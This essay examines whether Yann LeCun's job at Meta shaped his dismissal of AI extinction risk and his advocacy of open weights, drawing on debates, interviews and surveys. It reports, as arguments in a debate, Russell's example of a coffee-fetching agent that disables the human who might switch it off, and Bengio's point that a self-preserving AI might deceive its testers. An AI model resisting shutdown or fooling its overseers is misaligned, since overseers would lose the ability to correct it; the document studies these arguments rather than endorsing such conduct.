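# Whether Yann LeCun's job at Meta shaped his dismissal of AI existential risk

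## LeCun's posts at Facebook and New York University, and his views before 2023

Yann LeCun is a computer scientist whose early work underlies much of modern machine learning. He joined AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1988 and developed the convolutional network there, a design for recognising images. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. From December 2013 until 2025 he worked for Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, and he remained a professor at New York University (NYU) throughout.

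LeCun rejects the idea that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of people permanently losing control over the future. He also campaigns for open weights, which means releasing a trained model's parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Meta, his employer, began releasing its Llama language models this way in 2023. In 2023 and 2024, critics suggested that Meta's interests had influenced his opinions on both matters. He argued for his views and voiced suspicions about his opponents' interests.

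A person has a conflict of interest when a private stake could bias their judgement, whether or not it does. A senior employee of an AI company has one whenever he speaks about how dangerous AI is, so in that sense LeCun had one for twelve years. It is much harder to establish motivated reasoning, in which a person reaches a conclusion partly because it suits him and does not notice.

### What he agreed with Facebook

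Around the time of his appointment, LeCun described how Facebook recruited him in an interview with ML Ball for NYU's Center for Data Science. Facebook first approached him and Bengio for advice on deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks. When the company asked whether he would join, he said that he was happy at NYU, saw himself as an academic in the long term and did not want to leave New York, and he suggested other people. Mark Zuckerberg then telephoned about founding a research laboratory and got the same answer. On a later visit to California, LeCun found that Zuckerberg would let him stay at NYU and work from a New York office up the street from his department. He kept his teaching, students and postdocs, and gave up only the directorship of the data science centre. In his public announcement of 9 December 2013, which Drobnis (2013) reproduced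 in *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence*, he likewise said that he would direct the new laboratory and remain a professor part-time.

The laboratory, FAIR (Facebook AI Research), published its work, though LeCun did not mention a right to publish in the interview with Ball. He later told The Next Web (2020) that the best scientists would not join a company that forbade them to talk about what they did. He did not fear that rivals would profit, because he thought much of the technology's value came from Facebook's ability to deploy it in its own services. He had made a similar point to GeekWire in 2018, when he said that Facebook never used its patents to stop others from using an invention. LeCun was therefore giving commercial reasons for openness years before Llama existed.

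LeCun had turned the job down before accepting it on these terms, and he kept a university chair to go back to, so he had less to lose by contradicting his employer than most employees do. But according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018), he spent 80% of his time at Facebook.

LeCun directed FAIR from 2013 to 2017 and was chief AI scientist from 2018 to 2025, according to Dartmouth's biographical page *Yann LeCun*. His role changed when Facebook hired Jérôme Pesenti, formerly of IBM, to oversee all its AI work. According to an article on the reshuffle that TechYes reposted, LeCun would focus on research while continuing to work on "evangelizing a positive outlook on the AI industry", which the journalist considered increasingly important to Facebook and Google. This is the journalist's interpretation, not a job description, but it suggests that LeCun's public optimism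 had some value to the company five years before the dispute. Smith (2025) interpreted his planned departure in 2025 as reflecting a fundamental disagreement about how to build more general AI.

### The argument over dual affiliation

Dual affiliation, or holding a university post and a company post at once, became controversial in 2018, soon after Facebook extended it to professors at the University of Washington, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford. Critics feared a brain drain. GeekWire reported LeCun's response that Facebook took only one or two people from each university, let them continue meaningful research there, and was "not too possessive" about intellectual property. The company was also giving the universities millions of dollars and planned to support doctoral students.

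Ben Recht, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros, all computer science professors, replied in a blog post titled "You Cannot Serve Two Masters", which argued, in Axios' summary, that the model harms students and holds back research and innovation. Other academics worried more about which questions scientists would ask. Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon told Axios that a university might study how social media changes the way people think, while a social network might study whether people who post sad things stay on the product longer. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, said that an industrial laboratory answers to its corporation, and proposed splitting working time evenly instead of 80–20. But Jitendra Malik, a Berkeley professor who had joined FAIR that year, said that researchers there set their own agendas and could publish results that reflected poorly on Facebook.

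Later research has not settled the matter. Yue (2023), who studied AI researchers with dual affiliations, described competing effects. A company may steer scientists towards applied problems that benefit it, but it also gives them data, engineers and problems they would not otherwise encounter. Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain* reported a surprising follow-up finding that professors who kept a university post while working in industry left worse outcomes behind them.

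Almost all of this concerned students and the direction of research. Hardly anyone in 2018 asked whether a professor on a company's payroll could still speak freely about the dangers of its technology. That worry does appear in Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, which lists independent critique and ethical scrutiny among the things universities lose when researchers move to industry. It doesn't fit LeCun neatly, because he never fully moved. His official Meta biography, *Yann LeCun*, listed his NYU chair beside his company title, and readers could take his views on extinction as coming from either role.

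### His case against AI takeover

No statement by LeCun about AI takeover from before December 2013 is readily found, so all his known statements on the subject date from his Facebook years or later. His interview with Ball comes closest to showing his views before the job. In it, he said human-level machines were far away and compared earlier AI researchers to people driving in fog towards a brick wall. He also said a robot would need some built-in signal that hurting people is bad. He was talking about what learning requires, not about catastrophe, but he later gave a similar answer to people who fear one.

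Two months into his job at Facebook, LeCun was sceptical of the singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence escapes human control or understanding. He told KDnuggets in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (2014) that progress that looks exponential may be the lower half of an S-shaped curve, and that futurists leave out the friction that flattens such curves. He added that "futurists have an incentive to make bold predictions". He was therefore attributing his opponents' views to their motives in 2014, long before anyone did the same to him in the extinction debate.

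By early 2016, LeCun had called an AI apocalypse extremely unlikely and at least decades off, in a Facebook post he tagged as not entirely serious. He wrote that it would take many stupid engineering mistakes at once, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes. He added that a narrow AI built only to destroy a malevolent general AI would win, since the general one would have to spend some of its resources on taking over the world. Muehlhauser (2016), a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, quoted the post in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. He objected that the people LeCun was answering feared a capable system that does harm while pursuing a badly chosen goal, not a malevolent one. He also noted that they too thought the danger was decades away.

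LeCun maintained this view in 2017, when he told the Wall Street Journal that human-level machines were decades away. Castellanos (2017) reported in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* that he thought a robot uprising was even less likely. On a panel with the physicist Max Tegmark, which AIPT covered, LeCun argued that orangutans are nearly as smart as humans but show no urge to conquer. Tegmark agreed that the Terminator scenario was silly but replied that intelligence is power.

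LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the full argument in September 2019, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They wrote that intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, but does not supply the goal. Humans associate it with dominance, they argued, because they descend from primates among whom clever individuals rose in rank and had more offspring. They also argued that AI systems will serve whatever goals people set, because they did not go through the natural selection that gave animals a survival instinct. The two expected armies to weaponise AI and worried about lost jobs and widening inequality, but they concluded that even in the worst case the robots would stay under human command.

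The essay set off a long exchange on LeCun's Facebook page, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, stated it mathematically, using a Markov decision process. This is the usual model of an agent that chooses actions, moves between states with certain probabilities and collects rewards.

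- The agent's only reward, *R*, comes from fetching coffee.
- A human in the model has some probability *p*, however small, of switching the agent off first.
- The agent can press a button that switches off the human.

If nothing else can go wrong and pressing the button doesn't reduce the reward, the agent's expected reward is (1 − *p*)*R* if it leaves the human alone and *R* if it presses the button. The agent therefore does better by pressing whenever *p* is above zero. This is true even though no one has programmed in hatred, ambition or a survival instinct, so the essay's point about evolution does not affect the result.

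LeCun replied that he understood the argument and thought it relevant only in a fantasy world, where people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine were foolish enough to give it such an objective. He had five answers:

1. Once the coffee arrives, the robot has no further reason to protect itself, and its owner can turn it off.
2. Only an "unbelievably stupid" designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguard terms.
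3. A competent one would also provide a way to add new terms when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared, as education and law do for people.
4. Physics limits any machine, however intelligent, and leaves it open to physical attack. A virus can kill a person without being clever.
5. A second machine, built solely to neutralise the rogue one, would win given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

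The last of these is the half-joking proposal from 2016, now apparently meant seriously. The first is true of a machine with a single errand, but Russell's result is about what the machine does before it delivers the coffee. The argument depends mostly on safeguards and correction, which the rest of the exchange discussed. Zador added that killing people would be a bizarre solution for any robot that wasn't omnipotent, since people would retaliate.

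Russell answered that designers already give machines the wrong objectives "all the time", because the field's standard method is to fix an objective in advance and optimise it. He gave the example of social media that maximises clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since dropped time spent in the app as a criterion, which he saw as normal correction. Russell said this supported his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun called the episode unremarkable. This is the only place in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence* where the conduct of LeCun's employer served as evidence, and he brought it in himself, as a success. This doesn't prove bias, but it does suggest that working at Facebook had given him part of his picture of how institutions catch their mistakes.

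By the end, the two sides had moved closer. LeCun suggested they agreed that no one can foresee every consequence of an objective, so people must be able to update it. He doubted that anyone would inadvertently build a system both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. "Existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such," he wrote. Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, since nobody had designed fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity. Bengio suspected that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of solving the problem but Russell would not. Bengio worried that as systems grew more powerful, mistakes would do more harm and leave less time to react. LeCun thought they were "arguing about the sex of angels", since they lacked even the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine.

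### Motive, testimony and how to tell

Whether Russell's inequality holds does not depend on who pays the people discussing it, and the same is true of LeCun's claim that designers can update objectives. But "extremely unlikely" is an expert's judgement rather than an argument readers can check, so most people who rely on it are relying on the expert. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disinterested expert would call the risk small nine times in ten if it were small, and three times in ten if it were large. Hearing that verdict should triple a listener's odds that the risk is small. If a stake in the answer raises the three in ten to six in ten, the same verdict should multiply the odds by only one and a half, which makes it weaker evidence but still evidence. The same discount applies to anyone who profits from alarm.

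How much to discount LeCun's testimony depends on how his job affected it, and there are four possibilities. The job may have changed what he believes, through motivated reasoning or years among like-minded colleagues. It may have changed only what he says. He and Meta may have chosen each other because they already agreed (selection). Or the job may have had no influence, and his views match Meta's interests by coincidence. Each possibility implies something different about his earlier views, how he acts when he disagrees with Meta, and his views after leaving.

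| | Views before the job | Conduct when he and Meta part | Views after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job changed his beliefs | More open to the risk than later | Few open breaks; his opinion drifts towards the company's | Slow change or none, since beliefs can outlast a salary |
| Job changed only his words | More worried than his later public statements | Silence, or the company line | Quick, visible change |
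| Selection | Already dismissive, and part of why the two sides suited each other | He keeps his view, and argues or leaves | No change |
| No influence | Much as later, but irrelevant to the hiring | He keeps his view | No change that follows from leaving |

There are almost no statements from before LeCun joined Facebook in December 2013 to compare with his later views. His statements from 2014 to 2019 are a partial substitute, since chatbots had not yet made extinction a commercial question, and his position barely changed in that time. But Facebook employed him throughout. His views since leaving Meta are also imperfect evidence, because he left to found an AI company, which gave him a new stake. His conduct during disagreements with Meta is probably more informative than his views before or after he worked there, at least as evidence against the idea that he was only saying what Meta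 wanted.

None of the tests distinguishes very well between selection, in which companies hire and promote scientists who already think the technology is safe, and no influence. Under either explanation, LeCun did not change his views to suit an employer. But selection would affect what the public hears, because optimistic scientists would get a larger platform even if every scientist were sincere.

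## The arguments of 2023 and 2024 over extinction risk and his employer

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led newspapers and governments to discuss the risk of human extinction from AI. In May 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed a public statement warning of that risk. LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with them, had not signed it when The New York Times published *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). Over the following months he argued the opposite case more prominently than almost any other scientist, and some of his critics began to mention that he worked for Meta.

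### What LeCun argued

LeCun made his case to The Hub (2023) on the day of a public debate in Toronto that June. Nobody yet had a design for human-level AI, he said, so asking how to make it safe was like asking for safe turbojets in 1930. He expected engineers to start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) where they could turn them off, and then make them smarter step by step. In a post of 2 April 2023, which DailyAI reproduced, he dismissed the "hard take-off", in which a system becomes vastly superhuman almost as soon as someone switches it on. He called this myth the only reason people were "hyperventilating about AI risk". He also repeated his 2019 view that the urge to dominate comes from evolution and not from intelligence, so engineers could build machines "to be subservient to us".

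LeCun also told The Hub that if nobody could make AI safe, "we're just not going to build it". As a precedent, he cited nuclear-powered cars and rockets, which engineers seriously considered in the 1950s but abandoned as too dangerous. He expected good people to have more powerful AI than malicious users, because good people are more numerous and better funded. His example was social media, where AI already did much of the work of removing terrorist propaganda and hate speech.

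He also proposed an AI architecture that people would control through built-in objectives and guardrails, according to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*. He admitted to The Hub that nobody had built it and that he didn't know whether it would work, but he concluded, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried."

The main objection was still instrumental convergence. Bengio, who argued against LeCun in Toronto, told The Hub that an AI trying to preserve itself might need to fool the people in charge of it. Gradual engineering depends on noticing faults in a weak system before building a stronger one, and a system that fools its testers would pass every stage. LeCun answered that a well-designed machine would have no such aims, but the design meant to guarantee this did not yet exist.

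Tegmark, Bengio's partner in the debate, doubted that people would stop. He told The Hub that researchers had long advised against connecting powerful systems to the internet or teaching them to write code, and that companies had done both under commercial pressure. LeCun's job seems most relevant here, because "we're just not going to build it" is a prediction about how companies like Meta behave, while his claims about turbojets and evolution have nothing to do with Meta. He knew the company from the inside and had reason to think well of it.

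He also made claims that were awkward for Meta. In the same interview he called autoregressive LLMs, which generate text piece by piece, "intrinsically unsafe". He doubted that making them bigger would produce human-level intelligence, and bet that they would disappear within five years. Kahn (2023) had reported a similar prediction a week earlier, in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*, from an event in Paris where Meta was presenting its AI work. Someone who was only repeating the company line would hardly have said this in the year Meta released Llama, which is itself an autoregressive LLM. But the prediction also supported his reassurance about extinction, because if LLMs are a dead end, their rapid progress is little evidence of how close the danger is.

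### April 2023: Yudkowsky, Tegmark and Upton Sinclair

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued with LeCun on Twitter in April 2023. LeCun thought it irresponsible to describe smarter-than-human AI as a threat to humanity's existence, and he cited corporate law as an example of how society controls powerful entities. Yudkowsky questioned the comparison because he wasn't sure that all of Meta's employees combined exceeded the mathematician John von Neumann in every dimension of brilliance, so people might learn little about superintelligence from their experience with corporations. When LeCun complained about the effect of such warnings on teenagers, Yudkowsky replied that LeCun was "a lead employee at… Facebook" and had contributed to many cases of teenage depression.

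Yudkowsky accused LeCun of hypocrisy about harm but did not suggest that the job had influenced LeCun's opinion of the risk. Some readers who discussed the exchange online did suggest it, in the bluntest version of the charge from this period. Two of them cited the novelist Upton Sinclair's observation that a man has trouble understanding something if his pay depends on his not understanding it. Another assumed that someone in Facebook's personnel department read everything LeCun posted, and guessed that fewer than one person in ten would publicly contradict an employer under those conditions.

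A good reply to this was that LeCun could have stayed silent if Meta restricted what he could say, and that nobody there was probably deciding how much time he spent ridiculing worried people on Twitter. The reader who had brought up the personnel department accepted this but described a subtler pressure. During an argument, LeCun might meet a point he couldn't answer, feel tempted to concede it, imagine having to explain the concession at work, and change the subject instead.

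The reply about silence therefore refutes the idea that Meta was dictating his posts, but leaves open whether his job gave him something to lose by making concessions. It also doesn't address Sinclair's point, which was about what people allow themselves to understand. LeCun's remark about LLMs two months later is some evidence on concessions. Asked which of his opponents' arguments he took most seriously, he chose the question of how to design AI for safety, then volunteered that the industry's current systems failed on that count.

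Tegmark also quoted Sinclair, in an essay that never named LeCun. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, published on 25 April 2023, he complained that many AI experts refused to take superintelligence seriously. He wrote that a "cynic" might explain this with Sinclair's remark, and noted that most AI researchers, including those who work on safety and ethics, get money directly or indirectly from big technology companies. But he believed there were also more innocent explanations, such as the difficulty people have in forecasting exponential change or fearing what they have never experienced.

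### The Munk Debate

At the Toronto debate on 22 June 2023, Tegmark and Bengio argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 67% of the audience supported the motion at the start. Global Nerdy reported that LeCun and Mitchell won by gaining 4% of the vote, so a clear majority still supported the motion.

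Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) introduced LeCun as "Meta's Yann LeCun" and did not mention his chair at NYU. He was the only one of the four debaters it identified with a company. His opponents did not mention his job in their interviews with The Hub. Tegmark came closest when he said that tobacco companies, like all companies, will always ask the public to trust them to regulate themselves. But he was talking about the industry, and he criticised researchers for being "flippant and dismissive".

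Mitchell, who was on LeCun's side, brought up a commercial motive and attributed it to the companies sounding the alarm. She said that telling people your AI is powerful enough to destroy humanity is "great marketing".

### October 2023: the accusation of regulatory capture

On 29 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit, Tegmark wrote that he would love to hear LeCun "make arguments rather than acronyms". He thanked Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, for realising that the case for existential risk "can't be refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone". In the post, which DailyAI reproduced, Tegmark did not mention Meta or specify whose lobbying he meant. His jibe was far from an allegation that LeCun held his views because of his salary.

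LeCun still seems to have taken it as an attack on Meta, because he answered by naming leaders of other AI companies. He wrote that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic "are the ones doing massive corporate lobbying". He accused them of attempting regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors, and said that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were supplying the ammunition.

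According to The Decoder, LeCun added that he had already made plenty of arguments against the doomsday scenarios, and that calling for regulation of AI research implied that scientists and their organisations were incompetent, reckless, self-destructive or evil. This last argument is weak, because three days later he wrote that regulation was necessary for products such as driving assistance, presumably without implying that carmakers were evil.

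Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, was making a similar accusation in the Australian press against big technology companies. On 31 October Hinton replied to Ng, not to LeCun, that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the existential threat, which he called a data point that didn't fit the "conspiracy theory". LeCun wrote the same day, apparently in reply to Hinton, that "you and Yoshua" were "inadvertently" helping companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open research. He was thus accusing the executives of self-interest, but not the professors.

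Also on 31 October, he wrote that at least one big technology company, meaning Meta, was releasing open models and "not lying about AI existential risk". He chose to cite his employer's conduct as a credential, which invited readers to treat his position and the company's as one. The post also in effect accused Meta's competitors of lying, although in another post that autumn he granted that Hassabis, at least, was sincere. Hassabis had as much reason to deny the charge as LeCun had to make it. In a CNBC interview that DailyAI summarised, he said that DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture and added, "I pretty much disagree with most of those comments from Yann".

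The accusation is a useful reply to anyone who thinks commercial interest always favours complacency, since an established laboratory might gain from alarm if it led to licences that smaller rivals couldn't afford. But it fails as a defence of LeCun, because it casts suspicion on other people without removing it from him, and Meta had its own business case for open models. LeCun continued to cite other people's commercial interests as a reason to distrust them. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026 he was advising people not to listen to chief executives about AI and jobs because "they have a vested interest".

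The Decoder offered a better defence. It said Meta might profit from making its models a standard, as Google did with Android, but argued that a scientist of LeCun's standing could choose his employers, so his statements should reflect his own beliefs. It even suggested that he might have started Meta's open-source strategy himself. His freedom to leave makes it unlikely that he was saying things he disbelieved, but it doesn't rule out selection or a gradual effect on his beliefs that he would not have noticed.

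### 2024: "just following orders" and "complete B.S."

The exchange with Elon Musk began on 27 May 2024, when Musk advertised jobs at xAI, his AI company, and LeCun mocked the advertisement. LeCun joked that Musk's recruits would be working on something Musk himself said "will kill everyone", according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk and Meta's AI maestro Yann LeCun almost come to blows* (2024).

An ordinary X user first brought up LeCun's employer. Tesla Oracle's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist barges Elon Musk's xAI job posting on X* quotes the user asking why LeCun didn't start his own company and try to do good, since "staying at Meta and telling others they are wrong is a bit odd, no?" LeCun answered that he was a scientist, "not a business or product person". Musk then said LeCun was "just following orders". LeCun replied, "You don't seem to understand how research works," and when Musk asked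 what science he had done lately, he pointed to more than 80 technical papers since January 2022. According to Gizmodo, Musk told him he was going soft.

Taken literally, Musk's remark means that LeCun said what Meta told him to say, which is the strongest accusation in the dispute. Musk offered no evidence for it, and he owned a competitor. LeCun's reply didn't fully answer it either, because eighty papers show that he was an active researcher but have little bearing on whether he also spoke for the company. He sometimes did. In September 2023, LeCun (2023) submitted written testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee on Meta's behalf, and the role he described in it included development strategy. His work therefore went beyond research, though he may have had no products to manage.

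In October 2024 LeCun told the Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI becoming powerful enough to threaten people was "complete B.S.", and two publications, one for gamers and one for digital artists, objected that he or his employer had a stake in AI. The headline of PC Gamer's *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us* called this the attitude to expect "from any company with so much skin in the AI game", which treats his opinion as Meta's. 80 Level's *Chief Meta Researcher Describes Concerns Over AI as "Complete BS"* was more direct, saying that he had a vested financial interest in the advancement of AI and that "the conflict of interest is just too apparent to ignore".

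That explicit charge is correct as a description of his position, but 80 Level didn't try to show that the interest had changed his opinion. One detail in its own summary of the interview suggests that it hadn't, since LeCun thought the industry was wrong to rely on more data and ever larger data centres.

### Researchers without his job, and the majority he claimed

Mitchell had no technology company to defend, but she told The Hub that she, like LeCun, did not expect AI to become an existential threat. Her reasons were different. She stressed that current systems have no desires or agency of their own and that society has many layers of protection against a sudden shock, and she was optimistic about governments' efforts to regulate AI. LeCun relied much more on the good sense of the people building the systems. Mitchell's example therefore shows that an independent academic could reach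 his conclusion without a salary like his, but it lends less support to his confidence in the builders.

Bengio, an academic who shares LeCun's prize and much of his expertise, came to the opposite conclusion. He told The Hub that recent advances had changed his mind, and that he would worry even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, given how little people had done about climate change over several decades. Neither the marketing motive nor regulatory capture explains his position very well.

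Hinton's case is harder to interpret. He gave up a post at Google to speak, which makes his warning more credible than one that required no sacrifice, and suggests that a senior scientist can find a company job confining. This doesn't show that LeCun felt confined, since a scientist who agrees with his company has no reason to resign from it. LeCun explained Hinton's change of mind without mentioning money, saying that Hinton had had "some sort of epiphany" that human-level AI might be 20 years away rather than 50 or 100.

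LeCun often said that most of the field agreed with him. In October 2023 he called on a "silent majority" of AI scientists and engineers to speak up, which led to another debate with Bengio on Facebook, as The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is* reported. He had defined this majority broadly, to include both people who did not believe in extinction scenarios and people who thought that humans could make AI safe and that open source was the best way to do it. The second group could include someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 10%.

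He had already misjudged the views of two colleagues he knew well. That spring he told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that he didn't think Bengio or Hinton believed AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability". Aaronson pointed out that Bengio had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and that Hinton had called such an outcome "not inconceivable". By the end of May both had signed the statement on extinction.

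Surveys give LeCun's claim only partial support. Tegmark's essay cited one from 2022 in which about half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading conferences and journals. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Most also thought superhuman AI was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. These results support LeCun's claim if he meant that most researchers do not expect a catastrophe, but contradict it if he meant that most find the idea preposterous. The headline figures don't compare company researchers with academics, which would be better evidence of the effect of a job like his.

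Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. LeCun doesn't fit this pattern, because he argued with Russell about instrumental convergence at length in 2019 and remained unworried.

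## Open weights, Meta's commercial interest and regulation, 2023–24

The charge of bias is stronger on open weights than on extinction risk. Extinction risk affected Meta's profits only indirectly, but giving models away was Meta's strategy, and legislators were considering rules that could affect it. Reporting on LeCun's remarks in Paris in June 2023, Fortune (2023) wrote that it was "probably no coincidence" that his employer had sided with open source, his and Meta's usual term for open weights.

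### How free models served Meta

Advertising brought Meta $131.9 billion in 2023, about 98% of its revenue (Meta, 2024). OpenAI charges for access to its models, while Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud computing. A good free model can therefore take business from these companies while costing Meta very few sales.

Zuckerberg explained this to investors in April 2023, in a call recorded in Rev's *Meta Platforms $META Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023). Meta was "not selling a cloud computing service", he said, which "creates different incentives for us". If other companies built on Meta's tools, Meta would benefit from their improvements, and its costs might fall. He gave a fuller list of advantages in February 2024, in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024). He argued that outside scrutiny makes software safer and cheaper to run, that an industry standard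 makes it easier to bring new ideas into Meta's products, and that openness helps with recruitment. Meta would give up little, because its data and products would remain its own.

In his open letter of July 2024, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", Zuckerberg added a defensive motive. Apple and Google control the app stores through which Meta reaches phone users, and he did not want a competitor's closed AI to restrict Meta in the same way. Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, quotes his statement that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" as it would for closed providers. Patrick Wendell of Databricks, which offers Llama on its platform, told her that Zuckerberg was commoditising the market, which means making models so cheap and interchangeable that nobody gains a monopoly. The business newsletter Stratechery had argued in 2023 that Meta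 benefits when many good models exist, even if its own is not the best, because its business depends on plentiful content. By early 2024, Perrigo credited the strategy with helping to lift Meta's share price, attract researchers and put pressure on rivals.

The terms of Llama 2 protected Meta's commercial interest. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed a special licence, a condition aimed mainly at Meta's largest competitors. Meta also kept the training data secret. The Open Source Initiative objected that Meta was confusing people by calling such a release "open source".

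But the commercial case was not obvious to everyone. Meta expected to invest up to $40 billion in 2024, and Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, told Goldman that giving Llama away was "hard to justify" in purely economic terms. Stratechery reported that Meta had released four AI models within a few months under four different licences, and inferred that the company saw an opportunity but did not yet know how to use it. In early 2023 some of Meta's own executives thought keeping the models closed was in the company's interest.

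### What Meta's leaders said about extinction

Zuckerberg dismissed the danger long before Llama existed. TheBlaze (2016) quoted him as saying that the idea of AI as a huge danger "seems far-fetched to me" and that disasters from disease or violence were much more likely. In 2017 he called doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible", according to Clifford. Fortune (2023) reported that Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, told the BBC the day after Llama 2's release that many existential warnings concerned "models that don't currently exist". In his July 2024 letter Zuckerberg called the catastrophic scenarios science fiction and argued that open models would be safer against most of them because more people could examine the systems.

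LeCun therefore agreed with Zuckerberg, his employer. Working at Meta could have shaped his view, since a scientist whose superiors all think a fear is silly rarely has to defend dismissing it. Zuckerberg could equally have chosen LeCun because he already held that view, since Zuckerberg had little reason to give a platform to a chief scientist who thought the company's research might end in disaster. The dates do not show which explanation is right. Zuckerberg's 2016 comment came two years after LeCun joined, so Zuckerberg may even have taken the view from him.

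Zuckerberg and LeCun differed on how long openness should last. Zuckerberg said in 2023 that Meta would need to reconsider if AI reached superintelligence, according to The Decoder. BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness* quotes a similar reservation, that Meta would stop releasing models if a qualitative change in their abilities made release irresponsible. When TIME asked LeCun in January 2024 whether Meta's approach would remain appropriate as AI approached human-level intelligence, he replied, "The first-order answer is yes." Zuckerberg's reservation left Meta free to close its models later, so LeCun's answer was less convenient for the company. An employee who was only repeating the official position would probably have kept the reservation.

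### Who persuaded whom over Llama 2

In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, and withdrew it three days later after critics found that it invented research papers. LeCun thought large companies were being too cautious. Fast Company Middle East's *Why Meta’s Yann LeCun isn’t buying the AI doomer narrative* describes a January 2023 tweet in which he wrote that Google and Meta could release something like ChatGPT but would not.

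At about the same time, according to The New York Times (2023), which relied on unnamed insiders, LeCun told Zuckerberg in a lunch queue that Meta should match OpenAI's technology, and warned that websites like Facebook could become extinct. At dinner Zuckerberg told him he was right. LeCun's researchers in Paris had a language model almost ready and wanted to release it openly, but Meta's legal and policy teams resisted. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned that an open release could attract regulators who were already watching the company. In February 2023 Meta released the model, named LLaMA, only to approved researchers and without a commercial licence.

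Within days someone posted the model on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies, but the model kept spreading. In June two US senators wrote to Zuckerberg about its possible use for fraud and malware. The leak also made clear how many developers wanted such a model. LeCun told Goldman that people wrote to Meta saying it could create an entire industry, "like a new internet". The messages went to him, Zuckerberg and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer. Meta's leaders began weekly calls about whether to open the next version.

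LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who led FAIR, argued that open release would improve the model faster and more cheaply, and so help Meta catch up with its rivals. Sceptics wondered how Meta could charge for something customers had come to expect for free, and what would happen legally if someone used it for hacking. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, recalled that Zuckerberg spoke to people on every side. By LeCun's account, Zuckerberg ended the argument by saying, "Okay, we're just going to do it." Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, free for research and most commercial use.

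Much of this story comes from LeCun. He repeated it after leaving Meta, in a conversation with the journalist Steven Levy, and French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he described himself and Bosworth as arguing vehemently for release. Goldman names LeCun and Pineau as supporters but does not give Bosworth's position, so Bosworth's part rests on LeCun's word. Al-Dahle confirms that opinions differed, but not that LeCun changed anyone's mind. The best corroboration is in The New York Times, whose sources described LeCun's researchers pressing for openness against the lawyers' advice, although those sources were discussing the first LLaMA. *Why Meta opened up*, by Nover, also credits LeCun with the proposal, but may be repeating the Times' reporting.

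If the account is broadly right, LeCun's belief in openness cannot have come from Meta's Llama strategy. He had defended open research for years, and he pressed for open release while Meta's lawyers were warning against it. At least some of the influence ran from him to the company. But the arguments he and Pineau used in the debate were largely commercial, so he was thinking about Meta's advantage as well as the public's. His success also gave him a new stake in the policy, because once Meta had spent billions of dollars on it, conceding that open release was dangerous would have meant admitting that his advice had been a serious mistake.

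### The arguments for and against open weights

LeCun's main public argument for openness concerns control over information. He told TIME that people will eventually get their whole "information diet" through AI assistants. He said no company on the American West Coast could have written Wikipedia, or could produce assistants suited to every language, culture and set of values. People around the world would have to help train them, he argued, and would do so only for an open platform. He compared this to the need for a diverse press. He also told Fast Company that openness was the only way to stop a small group of Silicon Valley engineers from controlling the technology.

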